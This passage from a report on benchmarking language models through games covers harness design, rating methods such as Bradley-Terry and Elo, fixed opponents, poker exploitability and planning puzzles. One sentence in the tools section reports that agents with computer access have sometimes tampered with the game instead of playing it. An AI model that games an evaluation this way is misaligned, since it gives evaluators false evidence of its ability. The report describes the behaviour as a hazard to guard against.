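| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 59 | 147 |
| Random play | 0 | – | 117 | – |

Most scores are averages of three runs, but o3 played only once because of its cost. In Candy Crush without the harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest and most other models scored close to random play. With the harness, Gemini came fourth. An evaluator using only screenshots would have ranked the models differently and concluded that most could hardly play.

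The harness did not help every model. GPT-4o and three other models that don't reason at length before answering scored zero in Sokoban with or without it. When Zhang and colleagues switched on one module at a time, the perception module helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, which have large boards with complicated layouts. These gains suggest that some models already had the ability to plan several pushes ahead but could not read the board well enough to use that ability.

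The right score depends on the purpose. A score from screenshots measures both reading the screen and choosing moves, both of which a person playing the game must also do. A score from text descriptions measures the choice of moves more directly, but applies only to a model given that help. The description may come from another model. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, the perception module uses o3 to describe the screen, so every model's score there depends partly on o3.

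Prompt wording also affects scores. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, scores from different carefully written prompts could differ by more than the normal spread between runs. The benchmark therefore standardised prompts in two stages. It started with a fixed format containing the recent turns, the model's comment on its last move and the current position, then used a program called DSPy to revise the wording automatically.

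Zhang and colleagues describe the second stage, in which five language models each rewrite the prompt over several steps, guided by game scores. The program tries each finished version on all the target models and keeps the one with the highest average score. In 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, this procedure reduced the variance caused by different starting prompts by 34 to 64 per cent across three runs. This makes the comparison between models more repeatable, but it may still be unfair, because the prompt with the best average can suit some models better than others.

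### Legal moves, memory and tools

Giving the model a list of legal moves prevents many errors, but it also removes evidence of whether the model can follow the game. On Pleiss and colleagues' random chess boards, for example, a list could have prevented most of GPT-5's illegal moves without improving its understanding of the boards.

A list of legal moves can also give away answers. Standard chess notation marks checkmate with the sign #, so a list for the rook endgame described earlier would include "Rh5#". In Dark Hex, a list of the cells that are actually empty would reveal the opponent's hidden stones. An evaluator can measure the effect of a list by giving a model the same saved positions with and without it.

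A model with too little memory often repeats a move that the game has already rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that the memory module tended to help in 2048 and Candy Crush, especially for models that don't reason at length. In 2048, the full harness raised GPT-4o's score from 70 to 107, while o3 stayed at 128. Random play scored 100, so much of GPT-4o's gain may come from no longer getting stuck rather than from better planning.

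Memory also determines what a model can learn. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models no record of earlier deals and did not identify the opponent, so a model could not learn an opponent's habits across deals. The choice of memory matters even more in longer tests, such as Pokémon and Learn2Play Bench.

Tools can also make the score measure something other than the model. A tool for submitting a move only standardises the format of the answer, but a tool for running code lets the model write a search program and play whatever move it outputs. The log of tool calls is then the only way to tell whether the model or the program did the look-ahead. Agents with access to a computer have sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing it, so the game engine has to run where they can't reach it.

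### Time to think

In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues studied time pressure with the STAR benchmark, released that March. Two models command identical armies on a map of hexagons, and each sees only part of the map. In the turn-based version, they have no time limit.

Among 14 models, Kimi-K2-Thinking won every turn-based match, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning, won 14 per cent. Qwen3-8B won 30 per cent with reasoning on and 8 per cent with it off. Several published win rates are exact thirteenths, which suggests that each model played each of its 13 opponents about once. If so, the gap between the two Qwen settings could easily be chance, but the gap between the two Kimi models is far too large for that.

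In the real-time version, where slow answers are a disadvantage, Li and colleagues report that the advantage often reversed, with models that reasoned at length losing to faster ones that answered directly. This matters to anyone who needs quick decisions, but it doesn't show that the slower models had worse plans. A real-time score also depends on the provider's computers and network, so the same model could win more matches on faster hardware. Kim and colleagues avoided this by pausing their war game while the model decided. In a test without pauses, the record should include how long each answer took and which orders arrived too late to be useful.

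Turn-based tests usually have limits too, often on how much text a model may write. In chess puzzles from Epoch AI, a research organisation, a model that uses up its allowance must submit a move immediately at its lowest reasoning effort. Every puzzle then gets an answer, but some answers come from a lower reasoning effort than the one being tested. Pleiss and colleagues instead counted Claude Opus 4.6's cut-off answers as illegal moves, although such answers don't show whether the model knows the rules.

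### Invalid answers

A model may answer with an illegal move, or with a legal one in a format the harness can't read. The harness can then ask again, end the game or substitute a move, and the choice affects the result. *LLM CHESS* reports that most games at Game Arena's opening exhibition in August 2025 ended in checkmate, but that some ended in disqualification for illegal moves. Such a loss shows that the model failed to follow the board or the instructions, and gives little information about its strategy.

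A rule that one invalid answer loses the game has a larger effect in longer games. Suppose a model gives an invalid answer 1 per cent of the time. Over 42 moves, about the average for one side in Game Arena's chess matches, the chance of at least one invalid answer is 1 − 0.99^42, or about 34 per cent, compared with 2 per cent over two moves. Retries reduce this penalty, but the model also learns from them that its first answer was wrong.

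Shadarevian and colleagues used software that first tried to repair small formatting mistakes. If it still couldn't find a legal action, it played one at random and recorded the substitution. Seven of the 12 models never needed a random move. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, at 79 of 23,734 moves, or 0.33 per cent, and these moves affected 0.8 per cent of its matches. Random substitution therefore can't explain much of the ranking. If a model had needed it for 10 per cent of moves, its score would have reflected the random moves as well as its own decisions.

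A low rate is reassuring only if the software reads answers correctly. In the same project, a bug sometimes replaced a legal answer with a random move. The researchers looked for matches affected by this bug or by an error in how one session displayed its rulebooks. They replayed 45 matches, excluded 21 and kept 58 that they could not replay. Removing the paired deals that contained those 58 changed no model's rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game. They could run this check only because they had stored the models' original answers as well as the moves played.

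### Swapping seats and sharing seeds

The set-up can also favour one side. In Game Arena's Dark Hex data, the first mover won 61.6 per cent of 2,424 games. That is an advantage of about 82 Elo points, more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

Each pair of models should play twice, swapping seats for the second match. In games that involve chance, both matches should use the same random seed, so that each seat is dealt the same cards both times. Suppose the seat called Alice gets the better hand. Model X plays as Alice and wins 5 chips from model Y. When they replay the deal with Y as Alice, Y wins 3 chips. Model X's average margin is (5 − 3)/2 = +1 chip. The first match alone would have shown X ahead by 5 chips, mostly because of the cards.

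If both models make the same choices and the game unfolds the same way in both matches of a pair, the two results cancel exactly. Shadarevian and colleagues report average margins for 12 models in each of 50 games. Of these 600 averages, 68 were exactly zero, and in 59 of those every pair of matches had cancelled. Because the two matches in a pair share their luck, the researchers treat each pair as one observation, giving 20,206 observations from 40,412 matches.

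Game Arena also pairs its matches. If only one match of a pair has taken place, the scheduler keeps the other in its queue even when the ranking of the two models already looks certain. Accounting for the pairing narrowed the range of uncertainty by about 12 per cent in bargaining and 10 per cent in poker. The improvement is modest, and evaluators still need many pairs, because a shared seed fixes the deal but not the models' choices. The same model can answer an identical prompt differently on another run, and one different choice may change the rest of the game.

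### A checklist for setting up play

- Test whether the model understands the rules, and check the rulebook against the game software.
- Give every model the same form of game state, and report any other model that helps to produce it.
- Make sure that lists of legal moves don't reveal answers or hidden information.
- Say what the model can remember, and look for repeated failed moves.
- Log every tool call, and keep the game engine out of the agent's reach.
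- Set limits on time and text in advance, and report how often each model hits them.
- Choose one rule for invalid answers, publish the number for each model, and store the original answers.
- Play each seed twice with the seats swapped, and count the two matches as one result.
- Record the version of the harness, and treat scores from different versions as separate measurements.

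## Scoring play with ratings, fixed opponents and perfect play

Evaluators have to turn thousands of match results into a score. The most common method compares the models with one another, but a model can rank first just because the others are weak. So evaluators also compare models with fixed opponents of known strength and, in games small enough for a computer to solve, with perfect play.

### From wins to ratings

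A plain win rate depends on the opponents. A model that wins 70 per cent of its games against weak models may be worse than one that wins half its games against strong ones. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this. It gives each player i a strength γ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

If model A is three times as strong as model B, A should win three games in four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the actual results most likely. With those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, counting a draw as half a win.

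Most leaderboards convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The rating is R = 400 log₁₀ γ, and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 63 | 59% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 191 | 75% |
| 241 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the gaps have a meaning. An evaluator could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction.

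The formula also predicts results between players who have never met. If A is three times as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A should beat C nine times in ten. Ratings therefore don't require every pair to play, but they assume that a single number can describe each player's strength against everyone.

### Game Arena's leaderboard

By 11 November 2026, Game Arena had rated 39 models on 147,015 matches across ten games. Plomecka and colleagues report these ratings for the top six and the lowest-rated model:

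| Model | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 |
| GPT-6 Luna (39th) | 78 | 69–86 |

Carbon's lead of 63 points over Argon predicts that it would win about 59 per cent of their games. If the two models played only each other, an evaluator would need about 240 games to tell 59 per cent from an even contest:

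n ≈ [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.59 × 0.41)]² / 0.09² ≈ 240.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a test of two equal models would wrongly find a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real 59 per cent advantage four times in five. The calculation assumes that games are independent and never end in draws.

The number of games needed to confirm a rating lead rises steeply as the lead shrinks. Argon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 points, which predicts a score of 50.7 per cent, and confirming that lead in direct play would take about 38,000 games. A leaderboard needs fewer direct games because it also uses each model's results against shared opponents. Still, only 11 of the 38 gaps between neighbours on Game Arena's list are large enough to rule out chance, so a model's exact place in the middle of the list means little.

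The ranges in the table come from fitting the ratings 500 more times, each time to a new random sample of the real matches, drawn with repeats. The ranges therefore reflect luck in the matches, but not the choice of games or the effects of the harness.

The models played 28,326 matches of bargaining and 8,838 of chess, so pooling the results would give bargaining more than three times the weight of chess. Game Arena instead weights each match by 1/N, where N is the number of matches played in that game, so that every game has the same total weight.

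Five of the ten games are board games that make similar demands, so weighting every game equally gives extra weight to the abilities those five test. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results. When they gave each category of game equal weight, GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-6 Astra for fourth place. The other five methods kept the same four models on top, as did removing any one game. The choice of weights therefore doesn't explain which models lead, though it does change the order further down the ranking.

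### Spending matches where they are needed

Playing every pair of models equally often wastes money on one-sided contests. Game Arena has a scheduler that works separately for each game:

1. Every pair starts with a target for each seating order, which is 20 matches in most games, 40 in bargaining and Four in a Row, and 100 in poker.
2. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the results so far.
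3. It compares each rating gap with its uncertainty to get a confidence q, between 0.5 and 1, that the model in front really is stronger.
4. If q is at most 0.95, the target stays the same. Above that, the scheduler keeps only a fraction 1 − [20(q − 0.95)]³ of it.
5. It requests however many matches the pair still needs to reach the target.

Suppose the target is 100 matches and q is 0.98. The fraction is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so the new target is 78. If the pair has already played 60 matches, the scheduler requests 18 more. If later results reduce confidence, the target rises again.

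The platform played 62 per cent fewer matches than if every scheduled pair had played its full allowance. At providers' prices, this cut the cost from about $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96 per cent of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16 per cent. The saving is somewhat inflated in the two team games because the scheduler counted each match as four results, which made its statistical confidence rise too quickly.

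Stopping early could change the ranking, so Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an older chess tournament in which 18 models played all 6,120 scheduled games. They replayed the tournament 200 times, drawing each pair's recorded games in a random order. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average and found the same top five as the full tournament every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly produced that top five in 54.5 per cent of replays. But the scheduler often swapped first and second place, which were only 7 rating points apart in the full tournament, and its ratings were no closer to the full tournament's than those from the even spread.

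The schedule can also affect the ratings. In a simulation, the researchers removed one model at a time from the leaderboard and entered it again. Each of the top three models ended 61 to 71 points below its real rating, mainly because the simulated scheduler stopped one-sided contests sooner than the live one had. That shift is as large as Carbon's lead. The order at the top looks secure, but the prediction of 59 per cent depends partly on which matches the platform scheduled.

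### What one rating hides

Game Arena also fits separate ratings for each game. Applied to Carbon and Argon, they give these expected scores:

| Game | Carbon's expected score against Argon |
|---|---|
| Checkers | 85% |
| Chess | 83% |
| Lines of Action | 77% |
| Word Association | 65% |
| Four in a Row | 62% |
| Dark Hex | 61% |
| Bargaining | 60% |
| Coin Game | 57% |
| Dots and Boxes | 3% |

Their average is about 61 per cent, close to the overall prediction. Carbon has no poker results. It ranks first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to close off squares. It wrote an average of 46,326 tokens (word fragments) per turn in that game, far more than any other model. An evaluator can't tell from the rating alone whether Carbon chose bad moves or lost for some technical reason, such as overlong answers, and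 would have to read the match records to find out.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached their nearly equal first-release ratings (247 and 243) in different ways, though by November they were 26 points apart. Their direct matches went as follows:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
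| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Opus 5 won 54 of 68 matches against Sol in four of the board games and lost every game of chess. Some of these samples are tiny, but the ratings for each game, which use results against all opponents, show the same pattern. Opus 5 is rated 284 points above Sol in checkers and 442 below it in chess. Which model appears to plan much better therefore depends on whether the test uses only chess or only checkers.

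The amount of reasoning may explain part of the difference. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 5 also wrote three times as much as Sol in the Coin Game and did only as well as Sol.

A single rating also fails when results form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time, and all pairs play equally often. Every player wins half of its games, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for each player in every match. If A and B had played only each other, A would be rated 241 points higher.

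The ranking then depends on who else takes part. If a fourth player joins who plays exactly like C, B wins 60 per cent of its games, C and its copy each win 50 per cent, and A wins 40 per cent. B now comes first and A last, although nobody's play has changed. This could happen on a real leaderboard if a company enters several similar models.

In the card games of Shadarevian and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 0.05 chips per deal, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.4 by 0.02, and GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two margins are so small that this cycle could easily be chance. Of the 47 pairs of models that played each other, 41 had results in line with the overall ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant, so cycles are not a serious problem for that ranking. An evaluator can check any other leaderboard in the same way, by comparing each pair's results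 with the rating's prediction.

### Counting chips or counting wins

Shadarevian and colleagues rated their 12 models by chips instead of wins. The margin of a deal is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips from an opponent gives a margin of 6. They fitted strengths α to the equation

margin = α_i − α_j + chance,

with the 12 strengths adding up to zero. Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more joined in September, marked † below.

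| Model | Strength (chips) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra † | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash † | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 † | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
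| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The top four are too close to separate. The September models have wider ranges because they each played only three to five opponents.

When the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to wins in the same matches, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with the ranking by chips, where 1 means the same order. Counting wins favours players who win often but lose heavily. For example, a player who wins 1 chip in each of nine deals and loses 12 in the tenth has won 90 per cent of the deals but lost 3 chips overall. The models were told to win as many chips as possible, so chips are the fairer measure here.

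### Fixed opponents

A rating that compares models only with one another shifts when the pool of models changes. This is how GPT-5.5 lost 27 points on Game Arena although its set-up stayed the same. Scores against a fixed opponent are easier to compare over time.

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its fixed opponents from Botzone, a Peking University platform to which people have submitted more than 200,000 game-playing programs. For each of eight games, it arranges programs into levels. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and programs at each higher level usually beat those one level below in 70 to 90 per cent of games. Where possible, a level contains several programs built by different methods, so that a model can't pass it by exploiting one program's weakness.

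A language model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games against a level. Its score is the level where it stops, plus its progress there, which is twice its win rate. A model that wins 34 per cent of games at level 1 thus has 68 per cent progress towards level 2. The main results, published in February 2026, include these:

| Game | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
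|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataxx | 3 (65%) | 3 (75%) | 3 (94%) | 5 (69%) | 3 (45%) |
| Reversi | 2 (21%) | 2 (47%) | 1 (73%) | 4 (75%) | 2 (19%) |
| Chess | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) | 2 (0%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (0%) |
| Texas hold'em | 2 (94%) | 2 (72%) | 1 (97%) | beat the top level, 4 | 1 (97%) |
| Mahjong | 2 (64%) | 2 (39%) | 2 (42%) | 3 (89%) | 1 (78%) |

The paper's caption labels these percentages as win rates, but they must measure progress towards promotion, because a model with a win rate of 94 per cent would have moved up. GPT-5.2's figure in Ataxx, a board game in which players convert each other's pieces, fits 15 wins in 32 games, one short of promotion. A model that wins 45 per cent of its games in the long run has about a one in three chance of winning at least 16 of 32, so nearby scores can differ by luck.

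The method requires relatively few games, because a new model plays only the fixed programs, not every other model. A level also has a concrete meaning, because anyone can look up which programs it contains. But level 3 in Ataxx and level 3 in mahjong are unrelated, so averaging levels across games is meaningless.

The levels also have to suit the models. In chess, four of the five models beat random play but won no games against level 1, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. In poker, Gemini 3 Pro beat the strongest programs available, so the test couldn't measure how much better it was. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Any fixed set of opponents will eventually become too weak, and the evaluator then has to add stronger ones without changing the old levels.

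Specialist systems and people can serve as higher standards for comparison. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) used both for battles in Pokémon Showdown, an online game in which each player commands a team of creatures. The players choose their actions at the same time, much of the opposing team is hidden at first, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns.

The organisers ran a separate server for AI systems and kept their own opponents on it. These included specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on millions of battles, both between humans and against copies of themselves. The organisers also provided a harness for language models that described the battle in text and could add a minimax search, with the model judging the positions. When the search is used, a good result reflects both the model and the search.

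To compare the systems with people, the organisers entered them on the game's public ranking, where thousands of people play each day. The strongest specialists were competitive with top human players but not better than all of them. The public ranking is noisy because its players and their favourite tactics keep changing, so Karten and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to each system's whole record on their own server. The game's usual Elo rating changes after every battle, which suits people who improve but adds noise when the players are fixed programs.

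More than 100 teams entered the wider competition, which ran in the second half of 2025. The battling finals had 16 places, eight for each of two sets of rules. Teams that built on the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs took 13 places, and independent learning or search systems took the other three. None of the finalists chose its moves by language-model reasoning. This is good evidence that specialist systems were well ahead of language models at the time, but the models of 2025 are now old, and the results cover only the systems that entrants chose to build.

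### Perfect play and exploitability

Even the best specialist may have weaknesses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has none that an opponent can use, because it guarantees at least a certain average result against everyone. That result is the *value* of the game for the player's seat. The *exploitability* of any other strategy is how far below the value a perfect opponent could push it:

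exploitability(s) = v − min u(s, t),

where v is the value, u(s, t) is the average payoff of strategy s against opponent t, and the minimum is over all possible opponents. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip into the pot and receive one card. The first player may check or bet 1 chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet must call it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

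The value for the second player is +1/18 of a chip per deal. To guarantee it, the second player has to randomize some decisions. After a check, they always bet with the king, never bet with the queen, and bluff with the jack a third of the time. Facing a bet, they always call with the king, never call with the jack, and call with the queen a third of the time.

Now take an "honest" second player who bets and calls only with the king. One equilibrium strategy for the first player is to check every hand, then answer a bet by calling with the king, folding the jack and calling with a third of queens. A different first player bets with every jack, checks every queen and folds it to a bet, because only a king would bet. The honest player's average results are as follows:

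| Honest player's card | Against the equilibrium player | Against the player who bets every jack |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | 0 | −1 |
| King | +7/6 | +3/2 |
| Average | +1/18 | −1/6 |

Against the equilibrium player, the honest player earns exactly the value of the game, as a perfect player would. The other opponent makes the honest player fold every queen and wins 1/6 of a chip per deal, the most any strategy can win against the honest player. The honest player's exploitability is therefore 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, or about 0.22 chips per deal.

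The equilibrium player doesn't exploit an opponent who never bluffs, just as equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors doesn't exploit one who always plays rock. It calls just often enough that bluffing with a jack earns the same as not bluffing, so an opponent can bluff always, sometimes or never and still break even. Breaking even therefore shows that a player avoids outright mistakes, but not that they mix their actions in the right proportions.

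### Language models against perfect play

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of their 50 card games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against these strategies, playing each deal from both seats. Five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95 per cent range −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

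The range allows for a real loss of up to a quarter of a chip, so the researchers also checked 66,306 decisions from the tournament, in 24 of the solved games. The *regret* of a decision is how many chips it gives up compared with the best action, if both players play the rest of the deal at equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. For the frontier models together, the share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98 per cent in the easiest third of the games to 93 per cent in the hardest, and for the weakest it fell from 89 to 69 per cent. This is strong evidence that the best models rarely make outright mistakes in small card games.

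But a player with zero regret, like one who breaks even, can still be exploitable. The honest player in Kuhn poker, for example, would have zero regret on every decision. To test for mixing, the researchers found situations in which perfect play has to be unpredictable and gave models the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra varied its answer in only 9 per cent of these situations. An opponent who knew its habits in these situations could win about 0.02 chips per deal, compared with 0.06 for the top models on average and 0.13 for the weakest.

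These amounts are small, but they don't measure the models' full exploitability, because the calculation assumes perfect play everywhere else in the deal. Measuring that would require asking a model many times about every situation it could meet, then calculating the best response to its answers. To exploit the model fully, an opponent would also need to know those answers. How well a model plays when it knows the opposing program is a separate question.

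Playing close to equilibrium doesn't guarantee a high place on a leaderboard either. In one game with three cards, both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff. It ranked first overall but was well below average in this game, though it played few deals of it and luck may have contributed. GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium but folded its queens when an opponent bet, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed.

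The other 23 games have no such scores, and most are too large to solve on one machine. An equilibrium specifies a probability for every action in every situation, and sampling alone found millions of different situations in one of the hardest games. Real poker is even larger. Researchers have essentially solved two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, but not the no-limit version that Game Arena uses.

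Models also differ most in the unsolved games. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is 3.3 chips across all 50 games and 5.6 in the eight hardest. Higher stakes explain some of this difference, and adjusting for them reduces the ratio between the two gaps from 1.7 to 1.35. Shadarevian and colleagues also used the models' results to decide which of the five properties make a game hard, which favours a wide gap. But the gap is still 5.2 chips when the eight games are chosen by temporal contingency alone, without using any results. Only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough for the researchers to score decisions exactly, so the 93 per cent there is based on just those two. For the other 14, matches between models are the only practical way to rank the models.

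## Testing whether a model looks ahead

Ratings and comparisons with perfect play measure how good a model's moves are, but not how the model found them. A strong move may come from memory, from a rule of thumb such as "block any row of three", or from a search through what could happen next. To tell these apart, researchers give the model unfamiliar problems where the obvious move is wrong, or examine what it wrote and computed before it moved.

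Researchers disagree about whether language models can plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that models cannot plan by themselves. In their view, a model has learned roughly how a kind of task usually goes, and people mistake this for the ability to write a plan that works when carried out. They proposed that models should suggest plans and an exact checking program should accept or reject them.

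*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main reason to doubt that language models look ahead. A model produces its text one piece at a time, which seems to leave no room for systematic search and backtracking. Reasoning models weaken this argument because they can write out one line of play, reject it and start another before they answer. Researchers who think models do look ahead point to these models' results in mathematics, programming contests and games.

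### Planning puzzles with checkable answers

Much of the dispute has been about puzzles whose solutions a computer can check step by step. The best known is Blocksworld, in which a player moves one block at a time and can only move a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C immediately achieves half the goal, but it buries A under two blocks. A player who looks ahead will instead put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

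*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on Blocksworld and seven other kinds of puzzle from a 2023 planning competition. The researchers generated 45 new tasks of each kind, or 360 in total. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a widely used earlier test. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. None of the models had tools. For comparison, the researchers also ran specialist planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

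They also replaced all the names in every task, such as "block" and "on", with random strings that gave no clue to what the puzzle was about. The change makes no difference to a planning program.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
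| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The claim that language models cannot produce working plans by themselves is therefore out of date, at least for these puzzles. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. The programs still need far less computation, typically solving a task in seconds on a single processor core.

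Disguising the names doesn't completely rule out the use of memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because disguising the names reduced the number of solved tasks by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

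A model can produce a valid plan without searching for it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs no look-ahead, although it wastes moves. When a model uses it on hundreds of blocks, the task mainly tests whether the model can keep track of a long list without a mistake.

Puzzles in which an early mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable are better tests of look-ahead, and the results on them are mixed. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on painted ones, so they can trap themselves. Gemini solved 25 of these tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 21.

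An evaluator can also ask for the shortest plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were consistently close to the shortest possible, both in Blocksworld and in a version disguised as a problem about graphs (networks of points and links). This rules out the strategy of putting every block on the table first, but the plans could have come from a better rule of thumb, such as leaving alone any block already in its final place.

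Disguised names can lower a model's score even when the puzzle is small. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the terms that describe a Blocksworld position, without changing the possible moves or the shortest plans. A language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no terms renamed to 40 per cent with all of them renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were impossible or didn't make sense. Since the puzzle was the same, the fall must come from trouble with the vocabulary, so a low score on a disguised puzzle doesn't show that a model can't look ahead.

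Debnath and colleagues also found an easy way to estimate the length of a puzzle's shortest plan without solving the puzzle. They used an old formula from planning research, which assumes that no action undoes the effects of another. Across three kinds of puzzle, its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the true lengths. An evaluator can use the formula to choose puzzles of different difficulty, though a long plan doesn't always require much look-ahead.

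Unsolvable puzzles can also help test whether a model looks ahead. An exhaustive search shows that no plan exists, but a player following a familiar procedure may write out a plan anyway. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in 1,800 attempts. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in fewer than 10 per cent of their attempts at the unsolvable tasks.

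On the solvable tasks, the best success rate was 78 per cent when models wrote a complete plan in advance, and 40 per cent when they acted one step at a time and an impossible action ended the attempt. Acting step by step should be no harder, because a model could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. Instead, the models usually acted without checking the current situation.

The researchers also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method in which software makes a model propose several continuations and compare them. It used more than ten times as much text as a direct answer but did not clearly improve the results. The models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old by late 2026, so stronger models may do much better.

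### Turning reasoning traces into search trees

Chen and colleagues tested look-ahead more directly, by comparing the future moves that models wrote about with the moves they chose. The models played four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players could place a piece in any empty cell, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom. Much less has been written about this game than about chess, and psychologists had already studied how people plan in it.

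The researchers published their results in May 2026. Each of the 27 models played four games against every other model, for a total of 1,404 games. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning. The analysis therefore used only the other 14, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, which produced 9,696 full reasoning traces.

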